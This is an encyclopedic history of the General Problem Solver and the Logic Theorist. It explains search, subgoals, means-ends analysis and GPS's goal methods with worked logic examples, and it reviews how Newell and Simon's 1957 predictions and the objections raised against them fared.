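# The General Problem Solver and the expectation that a few general methods would suffice

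## Problem solving as search: the ideas behind the hope

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a computer program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began to design in 1957. They wanted it to solve many kinds of problems with one set of methods, roughly as people do. Earlier programs each handled a single task. GPS kept its problem-solving procedure separate from the description of any particular task, so in principle a user could describe a new puzzle to it without changing the procedure. It became the main test of the general-methods expectation, the belief among leading artificial intelligence researchers between about 1957 and 1969 that a few methods independent of subject matter would suffice for general intelligence. GPS solved problems from several fields, but only small ones. In the 1970s, much of artificial intelligence research turned to programs that relied on specialist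 knowledge. General methods came back later, in a form that included learning on a very large scale.

The expectation grew out of Newell and Simon's theory that people solve an unfamiliar problem by searching. They tentatively choose an action, anticipate its outcome, judge it, and back up if they do not like it. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, the psychologist Ohlsson (2012) regards this theory as the pair's main enduring contribution, though a seriously incomplete one.

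### States, operators and the search tree

The Tower of Hanoi, a small puzzle, illustrates the basic terms of problem solving as search. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the rightmost peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on top of a smaller one. A state is a situation in the problem, here one of the 27 arrangements of the discs that the puzzle allows. An operator is a permitted step that turns one state into another, here a legal move of one disc. The goal is the state the player wants to reach, and a solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal.

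The possible chains form a search tree. The root is the starting state, where only two moves are legal, because only the smallest disc is free and it can go to either empty peg. Each of these moves leads to a state with three legal moves, one of which puts the disc back. After two moves the tree has six branches, and after three it has 16. The shortest solution takes seven moves, and by then there are 1,086 branches, only one of which ends at the goal.

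Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), two of Newell's later collaborators, use the term "problem space" in *In Pursuit of Mind* for the operators together with all the states one could reach. They point out that a solver produces new states only as it applies operators, so it visits a small part of this space. Its success depends on which part it visits.

### Combinatorial explosion and the value of a subgoal

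A computer can easily run through 1,086 chains, but the number grows quickly with each added step. If every state offers ten operators and the solution takes ten steps, there are 10^10 chains, or ten billion, and each further step multiplies the number by ten. This is the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware helps little, since a machine ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. The JOHNNIAC, the computer Newell, Shaw and Simon used in the 1950s, performed about 15,000 operations a second, according to their 1958 paper *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. Even at one chain per operation, which is far too generous, ten billion chains would have taken more than a week.

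Now suppose the solver is given a state halfway along a solution. The problem splits into two problems of five steps, each with 10^5 chains, and the total falls to 2 × 10^5. The same machine at the same generous rate would finish in about 13 seconds. In general, with b choices at each step and a solution d steps long, a halfway subgoal reduces the number of chains from b^d to 2 × b^(d/2). More subgoals reduce it further, and one after every second step leaves 500 chains in the ten-step problem.

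The Tower of Hanoi has an obvious subgoal of this kind. The largest disc can move to the right-hand peg only when both smaller discs are on the middle one. A player who aims for that arrangement first has to find three moves, then one, then three more, and must examine at most 46 chains of moves.

Subgoals looked like the key to intelligence because the same arithmetic applies to algebra or planning a journey as to discs and pegs, so a program with a general way of finding good subgoals would have had an answer to the explosion in every subject. But the solver first has to find the halfway state. Even a rough idea of it helps greatly. With ten candidates, only one of them right, the solver faces at most 2 × 10^6 chains, still 5,000 times fewer than with no subgoal, but with 50,000 candidates the advantage disappears. The hope therefore depended on whether a method with no special knowledge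 of a subject could produce a short list of candidates.

### Heuristics, representations and weak methods

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing success. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the rule "Do not undo the move you have just made" cuts the usual three choices to two. Ohlsson distinguishes preferences, which favour one action over another before the outcome is known, from evaluations, which grade the outcome. In chess, counting the pieces left after an imagined exchange is an evaluation. Heuristic search looks for a chain of operators from start to goal, using such rules to avoid trying every chain.

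How much searching a problem needs also depends on its representation, the form in which someone describes its states, operators and goal to a program. Laird and Rosenbloom use the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which ten letters stand for ten different digits and D is 5. If a state records only the digits assigned to letters, 362,880 complete assignments remain to test. If it also records the carries between columns and whether each digit is odd or even, the last column, D + D, gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. The next column, L + L + 1, then shows that R is odd. These deductions are possible because someone noticed that carries matter and added them to the description.

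Programs can be compared by their generality, which is the range of problems they can attempt, and their power, which is how many of those they solve, how well, and with how much computation. A program that contains only the recipe for the Tower of Hanoi has great power on that puzzle and no generality. Another program could produce every chain of operators in turn and check whether each one reaches the goal. It could attempt any problem whose operators can be listed and whose goal can be recognised, but the combinatorial explosion would defeat it on most of them. This procedure, generate-and-test, is an example of what Newell in 1969 called a weak method, one that needs little information about the task and so applies widely, but solves little by itself. The expectation that a few general methods would suffice was in effect a bet that a program could have wide generality without losing power.

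### The Logic Theorist

When Newell, Shaw and Simon made that bet, they already had a working program. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where Newell joined him in 1955. They had planned to write a chess program, switched to geometry, and then settled on logic. Laird and Rosenbloom report that they chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. On 15 December 1955 Simon worked through the program by hand and found it feasible. Moews and Shrager (2026) recount in *Executable Archaeology* that in later hand runs his wife, his children and some graduate students acted as the components of the computer. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had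 invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof that August.

The Logic Theorist worked in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements (p, q, r) and the connectives between them, such as "not", "or" and "implies". It started from five axioms, including "(p or p) implies p". A proof is a sequence of expressions in which each line is an axiom or a previously proved theorem, or follows from earlier lines by the rules of inference. Like the rules of chess, these rules define the legal steps without showing which ones are useful, and the legal sequences vastly outnumber the useful ones.

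To choose among them the program had a handful of methods, most of which work backwards from the target expression:

- Substitution looks for a stored axiom or theorem that becomes the target once one replaces its variables, or rewrites a connective by its definition ("A implies B" means "not-A or B").
- Detachment takes a target B, finds a stored theorem of the form "A implies B", and makes A the new problem.
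- Chaining applies to targets of the form "a implies c". If "a implies b" is already in store, it remains to prove "b implies c"; if "b implies c" is in store, it remains to prove "a implies b".

The program tried the methods in that order, kept a list of the subproblems that detachment and chaining produced, and applied the same methods to each one. It skipped any subproblem it had already failed to solve. The subproblems form a search tree that grows as the program works.

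Newell and colleagues trace the program's route to a proof of "p implies p". Substitution fails because memory holds no theorem similar enough to work on. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", which leaves p to prove, but p cannot be proved because it is not true in general. Chaining finds "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p". This is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

In the main experiment, Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia*, in the book's order, and let it add each theorem it proved to its store. It proved 38 of them. About half the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. Its proof of a later theorem, 2.85, was shorter than the printed one, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

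Seventy years later, Moews and Shrager independently checked the result by running the first published version of the program, some 300 instructions that until then people had executed only by hand. It proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. The code needed repairs, including a fix for a substitution routine that looped forever. The original 38 proofs came from a revised version with unstated limits on time and memory, so the rerun is not an exact replication, but it leaves little doubt that the methods worked as described. It also shows that they needed little searching, since the program stopped taking on new subproblems after about 50 attempts at substitution.

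### Selective search

Newell and colleagues concluded that the program succeeded because its search was selective, and that the computer's speed had little to do with it. Their best exhaustive algorithm would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. Much of the reduction in search came from a similarity test that took little computation. The program described each expression by features such as its number of distinct variables, and tried substitution only in theorems whose description matched the target's, about a tenth of those stored. Working backwards ruled out more candidates. If the target is "r implies (r or r)" and the axiom is "p implies (q or p)", the first letter shows that r must replace p, so there is no need to generate other replacements for p.

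The comparison with thousands of years makes the program look somewhat better than it was, because it is with only one exhaustive way of finding a proof in the style of *Principia*. Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is valid only requires checking every combination of true and false, and none of the 52 theorems has more than three variables, so there are at most eight combinations to check. But the task was to find a proof, and the program clearly succeeded at that because it searched selectively.

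In other runs, the program's success and speed depended heavily on which theorems were in the store. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, but when the experimenters added one earlier theorem, 2.03, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. The stored theorems served the same purpose as the known halfway state in the arithmetic above, and they were available because Whitehead and Russell had put their theorems in a helpful order. A fuller store could also slow the program by leading it into more dead ends. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with every earlier theorem in store, but 15 with only the axioms and theorem 2.16. Newell and colleagues also observed that the time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in a proof, so selection had delayed the explosion but not eliminated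 it.

### From Polya's classroom to a general program

The idea of studying discovery as a guided search was older than the program. Newell had encountered it as a physics student at Stanford in the lectures of the mathematician George Polya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) taught heuristic, the art of discovery, to a wide public. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell took every course Polya gave. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) writes that Newell came away convinced that one could investigate the processes of discovery and that guided search had a key role in creative thought. Simon had read Polya's book too, and he credits their shared interest in heuristic for how quickly they found common ground when they met in 1952.

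Polya's influence on the program is harder to judge. He advised students to look for a related problem they had already solved and to work backwards from what they wanted. The Logic Theorist's similarity test and backward methods look like mechanical versions of this advice. But Laird and Rosenbloom note that the early work on the Logic Theorist and GPS contains no reference to him. They suspect, as Newell later did, that Polya's influence was implicit.

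Newell and Simon did share Polya's conviction that discovery is much the same activity whatever one is trying to discover. Simon maintained that finding a proof is selective search, no more "logical" than looking for a law that connects the planets' distances from the sun with their periods. If so, the selective part of the Logic Theorist should not be specific to logic. Some of it plainly was not, since a solver can work back from the goal and keep a list of subproblems in any subject. But the similarity test counted variables in formulas, and detachment and chaining were rules of inference turned into procedures. Newell, Shaw and Simon next asked whether they could separate the selective part from logic, put it into its own program, and use it on any problem.

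## What was expected of general methods, 1957 to 1967

On 14 November 1957, before GPS had produced many results, Simon publicly stated his expectations in a talk at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The talk was joint work with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contains four dated predictions and one much larger claim without a date.

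### The argument of the address

Simon began with the limits of operations research, which could so far handle only well-structured problems, those that can be stated in numbers and solved by a known and practical computation. Most important decisions in a company do not meet these conditions. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers, the quality of an education system is hard to measure, and most practical problems have no usable algorithm. Managers handle these ill-structured problems by judgment and intuition.

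Simon claimed that research was now explaining how people solve problems. He argued that people use heuristics, that programs such as the Logic Theorist did too, and that one could therefore program any large, fast computer to show intuition, insight and learning. In extracts from the talk reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that in "a visible future" they would be able to handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

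He warned that there were still very few examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors to a customer's specifications, one that played a fair game of checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which he believed followed Palestrina's rules of counterpoint. Each program did one job, so together they gave good evidence that many tasks could be programmed, but none that one set of methods would serve for all of them. In principle, machines could match the range of the human mind with thousands of specialist programs. But nobody could expect that soon unless what researchers learned from one task carried over to the next, so the larger claim depended on general methods.

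### Four predictions for 1967

Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

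Simon gave two grounds for his predictions: the programs that already existed and the speed of research. He did not appeal to faster computers. The chess and theorem predictions relied mostly on heuristic search, which Newell, Shaw and Simon were already applying to both subjects. The music prediction relied on little more than the pace of progress. The psychology prediction followed from their theory that human thinking is heuristic search.

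None of the four tests generality directly, since a program that can only play chess could still become champion. But many early researchers would have seen a chess champion as strong evidence for general methods. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts back to their original texts, quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall a faith that a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else.

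The chess prediction failed by a wide margin. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that a ten-year-old novice beat the program of Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves in October 1960. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. A stronger program beat Dreyfus before the ten years were up, but he was an amateur. IBM's Deep Blue, running on a vastly more powerful computer, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

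No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either. The nearest candidate was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's geometry program that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised it as a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. Gelernter had forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Machine proofs of important open problems came decades later.

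However, a systematic procedure designed for logic did better than heuristic search at proving theorems from the *Principia*. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems, while a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes, without heuristics.

The music prediction is harder to score because Simon did not say which critics had to approve. He reported that a competent judge found the ILLIAC's work aesthetically interesting. By 1964 the general opinion of its best-known piece, the *Illiac Suite*, was lower, and Burck passed on the remark that repeated hearings tended to exasperate the listener. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), written before the music generators of the 2020s, credits Simon with only one success in four, chess, and rejects the music prediction because nobody seemed to listen to computer music.

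Psychologists took up computer models slowly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would have expected early converts, and found that as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 the centre's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon had trouble even in his own department, where most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed close to behaviourism. Acceptance came with personal computers in the late 1970s, and the idea that thinking is computation then became commonplace. The prediction was wrong for 1967 and partly right later, when many psychologists adopted the vocabulary of programs but did not write their theories as programs.

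### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon made a broader forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that reading, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including work in rough surroundings, face-to-face services, and some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine.

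The context softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage concerns relative productivity, so people would still have jobs even if machines did every job better. Simon kept capability separate from economics, beginning the sentence about capability with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". The context does show where he thought machines were relatively weak. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes him as listing the use of the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device" among people's greatest remaining advantages. Langlois thinks the essay's account of how people and machines would divide work has held up remarkably well. The technological claim had plainly failed by 1980. It probably rested on the 1957 argument that heuristic programs would extend to ill-structured work, and if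 so, it is a fair test of the general-methods expectation.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was more definite in 1967, writing that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he listed machines' recent successes in playing games, learning to play them, and handling abstract problems and ordinary language, but he named no method that they had in common. The forecast failed, if a generation is 25 or 30 years, but it rested on the pace of progress, so its failure is only weak evidence against general methods. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, sets the forecast beside Minsky's remark to a reporter in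 1982 that the AI problem was among the hardest in science.

Hardware played a small part in these hopes. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He thought researchers mainly lacked the right program.

Minsky is often said to have made a bolder forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. The source is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied making the forecast, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to make it poor evidence. Muehlhauser also notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Simon and Minsky were leaders of the field, but researchers who expected slower progress had less reason to publish a date.

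### The guarded version

Newell was much more careful when he wrote for other programmers. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes GPS as a program for exploring the mechanisms of problem solving and how people solve problems. He explains that the name expresses a hope that the program would cope with many different kinds of problem. It also refers to the program's organisation, much of which did not depend on the task.

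The version he documented could work in two areas, symbolic logic and the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. For each, a programmer had to supply the operators and the routines for comparing states. The logic part filled about 2,100 words of computer memory, against 4,700 for the general core, so a new subject could require a good deal of new programming. In a paper of December 1962 that Dreyfus quotes, Newell also admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent.

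Some readers outside the group had similarly modest hopes. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a widely read 1960 paper, Licklider thought that existing programs rivalled people only in restricted areas and that GPS might remove some of the restrictions.

The public claims did not become more modest to match. Burck reported in October 1964 that Simon still stood by all four predictions, with three years to go, and that Newell and Simon expected a program one day to do practically everything a human brain can do. As an example of what GPS had made possible, Burck described a program by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT that predicted, with striking accuracy, which shares an investment officer would choose for a portfolio and how many of each. But Clarkson had first studied step by step how the officer made his choices, and then built a program to match. His success shows that the ideas behind GPS were useful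 for describing an expert's decisions, but not that GPS could have made those decisions without the expert.

### Contemporary objections

The mathematician Richard Bellman, a colleague of Newell's at RAND, objected within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wished to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." More seriously, he called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. If "think" is used loosely, success at one kind of task can be mistaken for an ability to handle every kind. Simon and Newell replied, in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. This removed the vagueness but made their claim much harder to defend, because a person who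 can think can do so about more than logic.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. But he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, partly because of "the difficulty of programming problems of any generality". He had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer.

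Dreyfus developed the case against generality at length. RAND had hired him to evaluate its AI work, and Brey (2001) summarises his verdict: the programs could solve certain specific types of problem, but gave no insight into intelligence itself. Dreyfus rejected the belief that intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity. If that belief were true, a method that worked on small puzzles would need only more of the same to reach everything else. He argued that people also rely on three abilities that heuristic search lacks:

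- Fringe consciousness is a background awareness of what might matter, as when a chess player notices a weak spot on the board without counting out moves.
- Discrimination between the essential and the accidental lets a person see what a problem turns on before trying any steps.
- Tolerance of ambiguity lets a listener settle what a sentence means from the situation, without listing every possible meaning.

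Dreyfus concluded that programs would succeed in activities that did not require these abilities and stall in the rest. As evidence he pointed to a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In machine translation, many researchers believed a full system was close once they had a working mechanical dictionary. After ten years and about $16 million of US government money, they still did not have one. Dreyfus quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed the field and explained that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. This is a strong objection to any forecast based on the pace of progress, because the speed at which people solve the easy problems is weak evidence of how they will do on the hard ones.

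Dreyfus's critics also had reasonable arguments. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Minsky's colleague Papert accused Dreyfus of relying on old experiments and of mistaking technical difficulties, which Newell and Simon had openly reported, for permanent obstacles. Papert, who also publicised Dreyfus's defeat by a chess program, complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. This was a good point, but it relied on more powerful hardware, which Simon had not done in 1957.

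Both men were partly right. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but when he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper he found its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was wrong that major progress in the remaining areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. The programs that now handle ordinary language run on digital computers.

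### Simon's defence

Simon never withdrew the predictions. In 1998 Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where he had published the one about chess. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

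Simon wrote this a year after Deep Blue's victory and two decades after psychologists had begun to accept computer models in large numbers, so he could fairly claim to have foreseen the direction of events. But none of his four predictions came true within the ten years he had set. The chess result also didn't support his reasoning. Deep Blue relied heavily on fast search by a machine built for chess, whereas Simon had expected success to come from selective heuristics that would carry over to other subjects.

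## How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped that means-ends analysis would find good subgoals in any subject. The method compares the present state with the goal, identifies a difference between them, and chooses an operator known to reduce that difference. It treats each obstacle along the way as a smaller problem of the same form. In a paper printed in Computers and Automation (1959), they illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where the boy is and where he should be is distance, which a car reduces. The car will not start, so the parent must now deal with the difference between a car that doesn't work and one that does. A new battery would remove that difference, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

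### Goals and methods

GPS has three types of goal and a main method for each:

- To transform state A into state B, GPS compares the two. If it finds no difference, it has succeeded. Otherwise it picks the most important difference and sets up a goal to reduce it. If that succeeds, GPS has a new state, C, and sets up a goal to transform C into B.
- To reduce a difference between A and B, GPS looks it up in the table of connections, which lists the operators relevant to each difference. It takes the first operator on the list and sets up a goal to apply it to A. If that fails, it takes the next one.
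- To apply an operator to A, GPS compares A with the operator's input form, the pattern that a state must fit before the operator can act on it. If A fits, GPS produces the new state. If not, it tries to transform A into something that does fit.

The methods call one another in a circle. A transform goal creates a reduce goal, a reduce goal creates an apply goal, and an apply goal can create another transform goal. Each goal stays open until the one below it returns a result, and the circle ends when a comparison finds no difference.

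A short executive routine controls the methods. It first evaluates whether a goal is worth attempting, then selects a method and runs it. If the method fails, the routine tries another. When none remain, the goal fails, and the program must find another way to achieve the goal above it.

All of this relies on the principle that one makes progress by replacing a goal with easier ones. The paper in Computers and Automation says that this principle is less self-evident than it looks, and that none of the chess or checkers programs written by then made essential use of it. The admission is notable because the people making it had predicted a computer chess champion.

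### Notation, rules and differences

Newell, Shaw and Simon demonstrated GPS mainly on symbolic logic. The letters P, Q and R stand for statements, "·" means "and", "∨" means "or", "⊃" means "implies", and "¬" means "not". In the example below, GPS has to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. If R stands for "the road is open", P for "the pilot is here" and Q for "the quartermaster is here", the first expression reads "The road is open, and if the pilot is not here, the quartermaster is." The second reads "The quartermaster or the pilot is here, and the road is open."

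The states are expressions like these, and the operators are twelve rules for rewriting them. The example involves three of the rules, in which A and B can stand for any expression:

- The swap rule turns A·B into B·A, and A∨B into B∨A.
- De Morgan's rule turns A∨B into ¬(¬A·¬B), or the reverse.
- The implication rule turns A⊃B into ¬A∨B, or the reverse.

These rules can act on part of an expression as well as on the whole, and two negation signs in a row cancel out.

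GPS also needs a list of possible differences between two expressions, ranked by difficulty. The table gives the ranking for logic, hardest first, with one relevant rule for each difference.

| Difference | Example | A relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| The goal contains a new letter | P, and the goal is P∨Q | A becomes A∨X, where X is any expression |
| The goal lacks a letter | P·Q, and the goal is P | A·B becomes A |
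| A letter occurs more often in the goal | P, and the goal is P∨P | A becomes A∨A |
| A letter occurs less often in the goal | P∨P, and the goal is P | A∨A becomes A |
| Sign | P∨Q, and the goal is ¬(¬P·¬Q) | De Morgan's rule |
| Connective | P⊃Q, and the goal is ¬P∨Q | Implication rule |
| Grouping | P∨(Q∨R), and the goal is (P∨Q)∨R | A∨(B∨C) becomes (A∨B)∨C |
| Position | P·Q, and the goal is Q·P | Swap rule |

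GPS treats any difference between whole expressions as more important than a difference between their parts. It uses this ranking to try to remove hard differences first, even if that introduces easier ones. If a letter is missing, for instance, putting the other letters in the right order first is of little use, because the rule that supplies the missing letter may disturb the order again.

### A logic problem from start to finish

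The 1959 version of GPS solves the problem with 16 goals.

| Goal | What GPS tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R | Finds a difference in position: R is on the left and should be on the right |
| 2 | Reduce the difference in position | Finds the swap rule in the table of connections |
| 3 | Apply the swap rule to R·(¬P⊃Q) | Must check the rule's input form, A·B |
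| 4 | Transform R·(¬P⊃Q) into the form A·B | It fits, with A = R and B = ¬P⊃Q. New state: (¬P⊃Q)·R |
| 5 | Transform (¬P⊃Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | Finds a difference in connective in the left part: ⊃ should be ∨ |
| 6 | Reduce the difference in connective | Finds De Morgan's rule first |
| 7 | Apply De Morgan's rule to ¬P⊃Q | Must check the rule's input form, A∨B |
| 8 | Transform ¬P⊃Q into the form A∨B | Finds a difference in connective: ⊃ should be ∨ |
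| 9 | Reduce the difference in connective | Rejects this goal, because it is no easier than goal 6, and returns to the table, where the implication rule comes next |
| 10 | Apply the implication rule to ¬P⊃Q | Must check the rule's input form, A⊃B |
| 11 | Transform ¬P⊃Q into the form A⊃B | It fits, with A = ¬P and B = Q. New state: (P∨Q)·R |
| 12 | Transform (P∨Q)·R into (Q∨P)·R | Finds a difference in position in the left part |
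| 13 | Reduce the difference in position | Finds the swap rule |
| 14 | Apply the swap rule to P∨Q | Must check the rule's input form, A∨B |
| 15 | Transform P∨Q into the form A∨B | It fits, with A = P and B = Q. New state: (Q∨P)·R |
| 16 | Transform (Q∨P)·R into (Q∨P)·R | Finds no difference, so the problem is solved |

The solution has only three steps: swap the two halves, replace the implication with "or", and swap P and Q. Differences in position rank as the easiest to remove, but GPS deals with this one first because it affects the whole expression, while the wrong connective affects only the left part. At goal 11 the implication rule strictly gives ¬¬P∨Q, and the two negation signs cancel to leave P∨Q.

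Goals 7 to 9 are the only false start. De Morgan's rule can change a connective, but its input form requires an "or", which is what GPS was trying to produce. If GPS had accepted goal 9, it would have looked up the difference in connective again, found De Morgan's rule first on the list, and returned to goal 7.

The example makes GPS look more direct than it usually was. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that they had concentrated on the correct path for lack of space, so their examples gave little idea of how much trial and error a problem involved.

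### Pruning the goal tree

GPS applies the test that rejected goal 9 to every reduce goal. It compares the new difference with the one in an earlier goal, and goes ahead only if the new one is easier. The reasoning is that a subgoal solves only part of a problem, so it should be easier than the whole. But "easier" is hard to define. In his 1963 guide to a later version, GPS-2-2, Newell describes three ways of combining the type of difference with its depth in the expression. He had introduced each to deal with particular situations, and none seemed appreciably better than the others.

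GPS-2-2 had several other ways to limit the search:

- A filter checks an operator before GPS sets up a goal to apply it. In logic, the filter rejects a rule if its main connective differs from that of the expression.
- GPS compares each new goal with the earlier ones and drops it if it is a duplicate. If the same goal has come up for a different purpose, GPS keeps it and lets the two goals share their results.
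- GPS also compares each new state with those it has already derived from the same starting point, and discards repeats. This catches loops such as using the swap rule twice, which brings back the original expression.
- Some differences are hopeless. If all that remains is a P where there should be a Q, no rule can turn one letter into the other, so GPS gives up at once.
- The user sets limits on the total effort and on the depth of the goal tree, and GPS sets one on the complexity of the expressions.

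With these changes, GPS-2-2 solves the same problem using only ten goals. The filter removes De Morgan's rule before it becomes a goal, and GPS now checks an operator's input form without creating a separate transform goal.

GPS can still try a goal that it rejected earlier. When an attempt fails, GPS can return to the goal that produced the current state and try to get a different result from it. It can also search the whole tree for goals that it never tried or did not finish, and attempt the one that seems best, even if that goal failed the earlier tests. The search therefore proceeds in episodes, each starting somewhere in the tree and continuing until the tests or limits stop it. Newell admitted that the executive chose between these options crudely. It mostly went through them in a fixed order.

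### Planning in outline

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. To compensate, Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method, which leaves out some details of a problem, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution to guide work on the original. The steps of the plan serve as subgoals, which reduce the search in the same way as knowing a state halfway along a solution.

In one example, GPS has to turn (R⊃¬P)·(¬R⊃Q) into ¬(¬Q·P). It ignores the connectives, the negation signs and the order of the letters, so the task is to turn (PR)(QR) into (PQ). The rules become simpler too, and some, such as the swap rule, drop out because they no longer change anything. One plan is to take out (PR) and (QR), then join them through the R they share.

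GPS then carries out the plan on the full expressions. It takes out R⊃¬P and ¬R⊃Q. To join them it needs one expression that ends in R and another that begins with R, so it rewrites ¬R⊃Q as ¬Q⊃R. Joining the two gives ¬Q⊃¬P, and two more rules turn this into Q∨¬P and then ¬(¬Q·P). The whole solution takes 25 goals.

A plan can turn out to be impossible to carry out, as GPS's first plan did in this example. Newell, Shaw and Simon still considered planning very powerful, even allowing for the time lost on bad plans. However, planning is not among the methods that Newell describes for GPS-2-2, which had the three main methods and a fourth for sharing results between identical goals.

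### GPS as a theory of human thought

GPS was also a psychological theory. Newell, Shaw and Simon asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and they designed GPS to reproduce what the students said and wrote as closely as possible. This aim probably helps explain why they kept to heuristics when systematic procedures such as Wang's could prove theorems faster. They used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle in the same way. People who moved physical pieces across a drawing of the river often remembered only the starting, present and previous positions, so one version of the top-level routine made GPS work only from the present position. The researchers adjusted the program to fit the students, which weakens a close match as evidence for the theory. Newell mentions several alternative routines for comparing logical expressions that came from trying to match different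 people's transcripts. Even so, Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still viewed means-ends analysis as a general description of the structure of human cognition, though he thought it needed the added concept of strength to explain why people's behaviour varies and why they improve with practice.

### The core and the task environment

A working paper of December 1957 described the first version of the program, GPS-1, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) followed a year later. GPS-1 ran on the JOHNNIAC, which had 4,096 words of memory, and soon outgrew it. The researchers rewrote the program for the IBM 704, 709 and 7090, which had about eight times as much memory. The first version for these machines, GPS-2-1, did almost exactly what GPS-1 had done but had a substantially different organisation. GPS-2-2 changed the organisation again,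 and by February 1963 there were also GPS-2-3 and GPS-2-4.

The general core of GPS-2-2 contained the executive, the methods, and the routines for managing goals. It took up 4,700 words and would no longer have fitted into the JOHNNIAC's memory. Everything specific to a subject was in a separate part called the task environment, which took only about 900 words for missionaries and cannibals. The programming language and support routines needed another 8,300, leaving about 16,000 words of working space. Each goal used 100 to 150 words, so the memory could hold at most 160 goals before GPS had to move some to auxiliary storage.

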